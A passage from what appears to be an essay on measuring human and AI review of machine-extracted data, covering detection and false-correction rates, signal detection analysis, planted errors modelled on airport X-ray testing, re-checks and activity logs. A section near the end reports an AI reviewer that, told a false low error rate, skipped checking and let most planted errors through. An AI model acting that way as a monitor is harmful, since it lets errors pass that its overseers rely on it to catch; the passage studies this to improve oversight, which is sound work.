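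They suggest reviewing a random 3% of the high-confidence images, which would be about 66,000. A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate the overall error rate. If the true rate is 3%, a random sample of 3,000 codes would usually estimate it to within 0.6 percentage points. Reviewers should type each code without seeing the model's answer. Rare occupations would need separate samples.

### Twenty-four confirmations out of 24

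A study of clinical trial protocols, the detailed plans for testing treatments on patients, did include a random sample. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) needed reference answers to test their company's extraction software. For each item, a language model compared three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models, then chose or wrote a final answer and rated its confidence. People reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random.

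| Values reviewed | How the researchers chose them | Share left unchanged |
|---|---|---:|
| 90,000 census codes | low confidence or unusual code | 31.9% |
| 40 protocol answers | lowest confidence | 87.5% |
| 24 protocol answers | at random | 100% |

Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from these results that their answers are about as accurate as fully manual work by two independent people, but 24 values are too few to support that. By the formula for clean samples, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%, even if the reviewers were perfect.

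The reviewers may have missed errors, and we can't tell accurate software from inattentive review by counting confirmations. If 1% of the answers were wrong and the reviewers caught every error, the chance of 24 confirmations out of 24 would be 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If 10% were wrong and the reviewers caught 40% of those, they would object to 4% of answers, and the chance of 24 confirmations would still be 0.96²⁴, or 38%. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 12% to about 29%.

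The low-confidence answers are hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers see the 35 confirmations as a sign that the model handles difficult items well. Perhaps it does, or perhaps reviewers find it hardest to contradict a plausible answer when the item is difficult.

### Counting the outcomes of a review

Lonkar proposes counting four outcomes, so that an organisation measures human review instead of assuming that it works:

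| Outcome | Example | Symbol |
|---|---|:---:|
| Software error corrected | 12,500.00 becomes 1,250.00 | R |
| Software error accepted | the reviewer approves 12,500.00 | M |
| Right value changed | 1,940.00 becomes 1,490.00 | N |
| Ambiguous value escalated | the reviewer passes a smudged amount to a colleague | E |

The rates below also need the most common outcome, which is a right value that the reviewer accepts. If A is the number of those, then:

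- detection rate = R / (R + M)
- false correction rate = N / (N + A)
- correction rate = (R + N) / (R + M + N + A)

Escalated values are best reported separately, because if they counted as detected errors, a reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by escalating everything. Replacing one wrong value with another counts as detection, since the reviewer rejected the software's value, but it leaves an error in the database.

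The correction rate is the only one of the three that an organisation can calculate without knowing the right answers, which probably explains its popularity. It can be very misleading. Suppose two clerks, Moen and Dahl, each review 1,000 values, of which 40 are wrong:

| | Moen | Dahl |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors corrected (R) | 30 | 10 |
| Errors accepted (M) | 10 | 30 |
| Right values changed (N) | 10 | 30 |
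| Right values accepted (A) | 950 | 930 |
| Correction rate | 4% | 4% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 25% |
| False correction rate | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Wrong values afterwards | 20 | 60 |

Moen halves the number of errors, whereas Dahl leaves the data worse than the software did. A manager who saw only their correction rates, which are the same, would think the clerks equally good, and might be reassured that the rate equals the software's error rate.

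If p is the share of values that are wrong, the rates are related by

correction rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false correction rate.

A low correction rate can therefore come from accurate software (a small p) or from a low detection rate. The census has the same problem with a high correction rate. Reviewers changed about two-thirds of the codes they were sure of, but nobody knows how many of the codes they kept were wrong.

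Leaving out the false correction rate can do just as much harm. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two language models reviewed a third model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The third model had answered 786 correctly. The first reviewer corrected 98 errors but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, so the total fell to 762. The second corrected slightly fewer errors, 93, but changed only 66 right answers to wrong ones, so the total rose to 813. Each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly on its own, so testing their knowledge of the questions would not have shown which was the better reviewer.

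### Telling errors apart and being ready to accept

A reviewer who rejects anything slightly odd will catch more errors but also spoil more correct values. Signal detection analysis separates this tendency from the ability to tell correct values from wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the idea to human oversight of AI in general, treating monitoring as a search for signs of trouble.

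The method assumes that each value arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects the value if suspicion passes a certain threshold. Suspicion of correct values follows a bell curve, and suspicion of wrong values follows a curve of the same shape with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. At d′ = 0 the reviewer can't distinguish errors from correct values.

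The position of the line is the criterion, c. It is zero when the line lies halfway between the averages, and positive when the reviewer needs stronger suspicion to reject a value. With D as the detection rate and F as the false correction rate,

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(D) + z(F)].

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Some papers reverse the sign of c. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does so because it treats correct advice rather than an error as the thing to detect.

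The CSIRO experiment on evidence for extracted answers makes a good test. Its detection rates follow from the published averages, as the previous section showed. The false correction rates follow from the share of answers that people rejected. Since 30% of answers were wrong,

1 − answers accepted = 0.3D + 0.7F,

so F = (1 − answers accepted − 0.3D) / 0.7. People with an AI explanation accepted 86.5% of answers and caught 40.5% of the wrong ones. That gives F = (0.135 − 0.1215) / 0.7, or 1.9%. The corresponding positions are z(D) = −0.24 and z(F) = −2.07, so d′ is 1.83 and c is about 1.15. The same steps for the other groups give:

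| Evidence | Detection rate | False correction rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Passages | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.15 |

The three groups were about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanation seems to have changed how suspicious people had to be before they rejected an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that similar overall results can hide different thresholds.

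These figures are approximate because they come from group averages, although people within a group surely had different thresholds, and because they assume both bell curves have the same width. Irons and colleagues also excluded some responses, so the share of wrong answers may not have been exactly 30%. If it was 29% or 31%, the explanation group's d′ would be about 1.7 or 2.0, which is enough to change the order of the groups. Its criterion would stay above 1 in either case, so the shift towards acceptance doesn't depend on the share being exactly 30%.

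If sensitivity really is similar in the two groups, training people to read more skilfully may be the wrong remedy. With the passage group's criterion, the explanation group would have caught about 80% of the wrong answers but also rejected 16% of the right ones. Making rejection easier, or telling reviewers to reject when in doubt, might shift their criterion. Nobody has tested whether the shift would last when reviewers read a persuasive explanation.

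Being ready to accept isn't always a fault. If a missed error costs k times as much as a needless rejection, the best criterion in this model is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (pk)] / d′.

For a d′ of 1.9, if 4% of values are wrong and a missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best c is about −0.4, so reviewers should reject readily. If 1% are wrong and a missed error is only 10 times as bad, the best c is 1.2, close to the explanation group's. *Beyond AI advice* reaches the related conclusion that leaning towards an AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person.

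### Planted errors and airport X-rays

All of this requires knowing which values were wrong. One way is to add known errors to the values being reviewed, as airports have done for decades to test baggage screeners. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described American X-ray systems that would insert pictures of fictional weapons and store each screener's responses for collection every three months.

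Today this practice, threat image projection, adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to 1% to 4% of passengers' bags on the screen. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was planted. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image. Screeners in the European Union whose detection rate falls below a threshold need extra training, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their results.

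In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so results on planted images are informative about how well screeners detect real items.

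Scoring one person fairly takes many planted images. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390.

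Suppose an accounts clerk reviews 500 values a day and 2% of them are planted errors. The clerk would see 10 planted errors a day and reach 100 in two working weeks, but would need almost eight weeks to reach 390. Results for a whole department would be useful much sooner.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers looking, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. If software gets 1% of values wrong, planting errors in another 3% gives reviewers four times as many to find. The measured detection rate therefore applies only while the planting continues, and a department that tests its staff for a month and then stops should expect them to do worse afterwards.

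The airport system records only hits and misses, so it gives no false correction rate. An organisation can measure this rate in an invoice queue by also including values it has already confirmed by other means and counting how often reviewers change them.

Planted errors should resemble the software's own mistakes, so the best source is a file of its past misreadings. Results should be reported separately for misread digits, wrong columns and errors of meaning, because people catch these at very different rates. In the census, reviewers saw up to 60 images that the model had assigned the same code. A random wrong image, such as an 899 among the 531s, would be too easy to spot, and a 324 among the 334s would be a fairer test.

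### Blind second reviews and random re-checks

An organisation can also estimate the rates from ordinary work. In a blind second review, another person extracts the values separately, as in medical reviews, and a third settles the differences. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 20 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 20 of the second's 24, which suggests a detection rate of about 83% and a total of 36 errors. This works only if each reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If some errors are so hard to spot that both reviewers miss them, the true detection rate is lower.

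Random re-checks take less work. Suppose a reviewer has approved 9,600 values and changed 400. A colleague rereads 600 of the approved values and finds 6 errors, or 1%, which implies 96 missed errors among all the approved values. The colleague also rereads 200 of the changed values and finds that the software had been wrong in 180 of them, which implies 360 caught errors. The detection rate is then 360 / (360 + 96), or 79%, and the false correction rate is 0.4%. Checking the changed values this way requires the software's original values.

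The 79% detection rate is imprecise because it depends on finding just six errors. The 95% range for the missed errors is about 35 to 210, so the detection rate could be between 63% and 91%.

Re-checks are least informative when the data are nearly clean. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found this for partial checks of AI-written text in which a few errors were hidden among mostly correct content. If 20 of 10,000 approved values are wrong, a random check of 200 will find none of them about two times in three. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation decides how many there are.

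### Noticing an error without changing anything

*EduPanel* planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and its procedure shows why a detection rate needs careful interpretation. Twelve experts first rated each video alone, then saw the AI's scores, stated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

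The experts clearly noticed something, since they gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct one 77% of the time. But they revised 21% of their ratings beside planted errors and 17% beside correct scores, so counting revisions would barely have revealed that anything was wrong. Of the revisions beside planted errors, 17% moved towards the false score.

Leaving a rating alone was often the right response, since the record contained the expert's judgement and not the AI's. In an invoice queue, the record contains the machine's reading, so a clerk who doubts 12,500.00 but does nothing has approved it. The census reviewers could at least attach an uncertainty symbol to a code, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend making this a standard part of the work.

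The experts' detection rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% correspond to a d′ of about 1.1, well below the values in the CSIRO experiment. The experts were also fairly ready to accept scores (c is about 0.7), but the main difficulty seems to be that a wrong rating is harder to recognise than a wrong location. Planting credible errors in such material is also difficult. The researchers altered 34 scores and later dropped 8, because the experts' consensus was unclear or the error needed knowledge from outside the video. An organisation should have someone vet its planted errors before using them to judge anyone.

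### An AI reviewer with a limited number of lookups

Planted errors can also test software reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review short financial briefs written by a smaller model. Each brief had nine figures drawn from three companies' official reports. In a faulty brief, one figure was wrong, such as a year-to-date amount or a number with two digits transposed. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's report at a time, and the system counted the lookups.

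| Lookups allowed | Planted errors corrected |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without the source, the reviewer corrected nothing. With one lookup, it did about twice as well as it would have if it had chosen a line at random. Each row is based on only 25 faulty briefs.

In another test, the reviewer chose how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each undetected error as 10 hours, so making all nine lookups, which took 27 minutes, was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it almost always made either no lookups or all nine, and it switched from none to nine at close to 4.5%.

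The researcher then changed the instructions to say that the error rate was 3%, when it was actually 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 planted errors got through. None had got through when the model was given the real rate. Adding a warning to treat the claimed record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

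The model corrected the error whenever it opened a line that exposed it, so the log of its lookups explained the whole result. The test used one model on one kind of document, and people are different because they can look at the right line and still miss the mistake.

Using several AI reviewers may help. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers and found that combining systems caught many more of them than a single system did. One specialised service found errors that the general models missed, but it cost $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for the leading models.

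### What activity logs can show

Many organisations have no planted errors or second readings, but their review software already logs what people do:

| Log entry | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source never opened | the reviewer didn't compare the value with it in this program | whether the value is right |
| Source opened | the page was on the screen | whether the reviewer read the right line |
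| Very short time on a field | a search through a long document is unlikely | whether the value was easy to check |
| Approved without edits | the software's value went through unchanged | whether it needed a change |

The most informative entry is one showing that the reviewer did not open the source. In their experiment, Irons and colleagues counted an article only if the participant spent at least 30 seconds on it and opened the PDF or, in the other two groups, the evidence for at least four of the five answers. An employer could use a similar rule to mark a value as "approved, source not opened" and leave it in the queue, without disciplining anyone.

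Review times are harder to interpret. The census program recorded how long reviewers spent on each group of images, but it had no pause button, so the researchers deleted records longer than an hour, assuming the reviewer had taken a break. They found no clear trend and inferred that quality had stayed consistent. They would also have seen a steady pace if reviewers had gradually stopped looking closely.

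Unedited approvals are hard to interpret without an estimate of the software's error rate. If 4% of values are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has only a 1.7% chance of approving 100 values in a row without an edit. A run of 100 unedited approvals is then a good reason to re-check some of them, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a batch of clear scans may contain no errors. The study of doctors' draft messages showed that edits don't prove careful review either.

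### Gaming, surveillance and leaks

People who know they are scored on planted errors may learn to recognize which errors are planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of planted images, and 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects in open trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who look for such oddities could score well and still miss a real weapon. A planted invoice amount in a slightly different format would have the same effect.

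Rewarding detection alone invites a cruder trick, which is to reject everything doubtful. Counting false corrections as well removes most of the benefit.

Staff may reasonably see all this as surveillance. The census reviewers knew they were being timed, and they told interviewers that it didn't bother them and that they put quality before speed. But the interviewers were two of the researchers, one of whom had done the same review work, so a reviewer with complaints might have kept quiet. The reviewers also faced no penalty for a slow or inaccurate month. An organisation that wants honest work should tell its staff that planted errors exist and use the results first to improve the screen, the instructions and the software. Only 20 or 30 planted errors per person are too few to rank individuals reliably.

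The most serious objection is that a planted error could end up in the real data. If someone plants 12,500.00 in the Lindqvist Tools record and the program crashes before removing it, the company may pay ten times what it owes. The planted value should therefore appear only on the review screen, while the database keeps the software's real reading and blocks its export until the test is over. For patient records and other data where even a brief error could do harm, reviewers can work on a copy of the queue.

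The software must also show the reviewer the real value afterwards, whether or not they caught the planted one, just as airports show screeners the real bag. Nobody has checked the real value until then, so its status should remain "unconfirmed".
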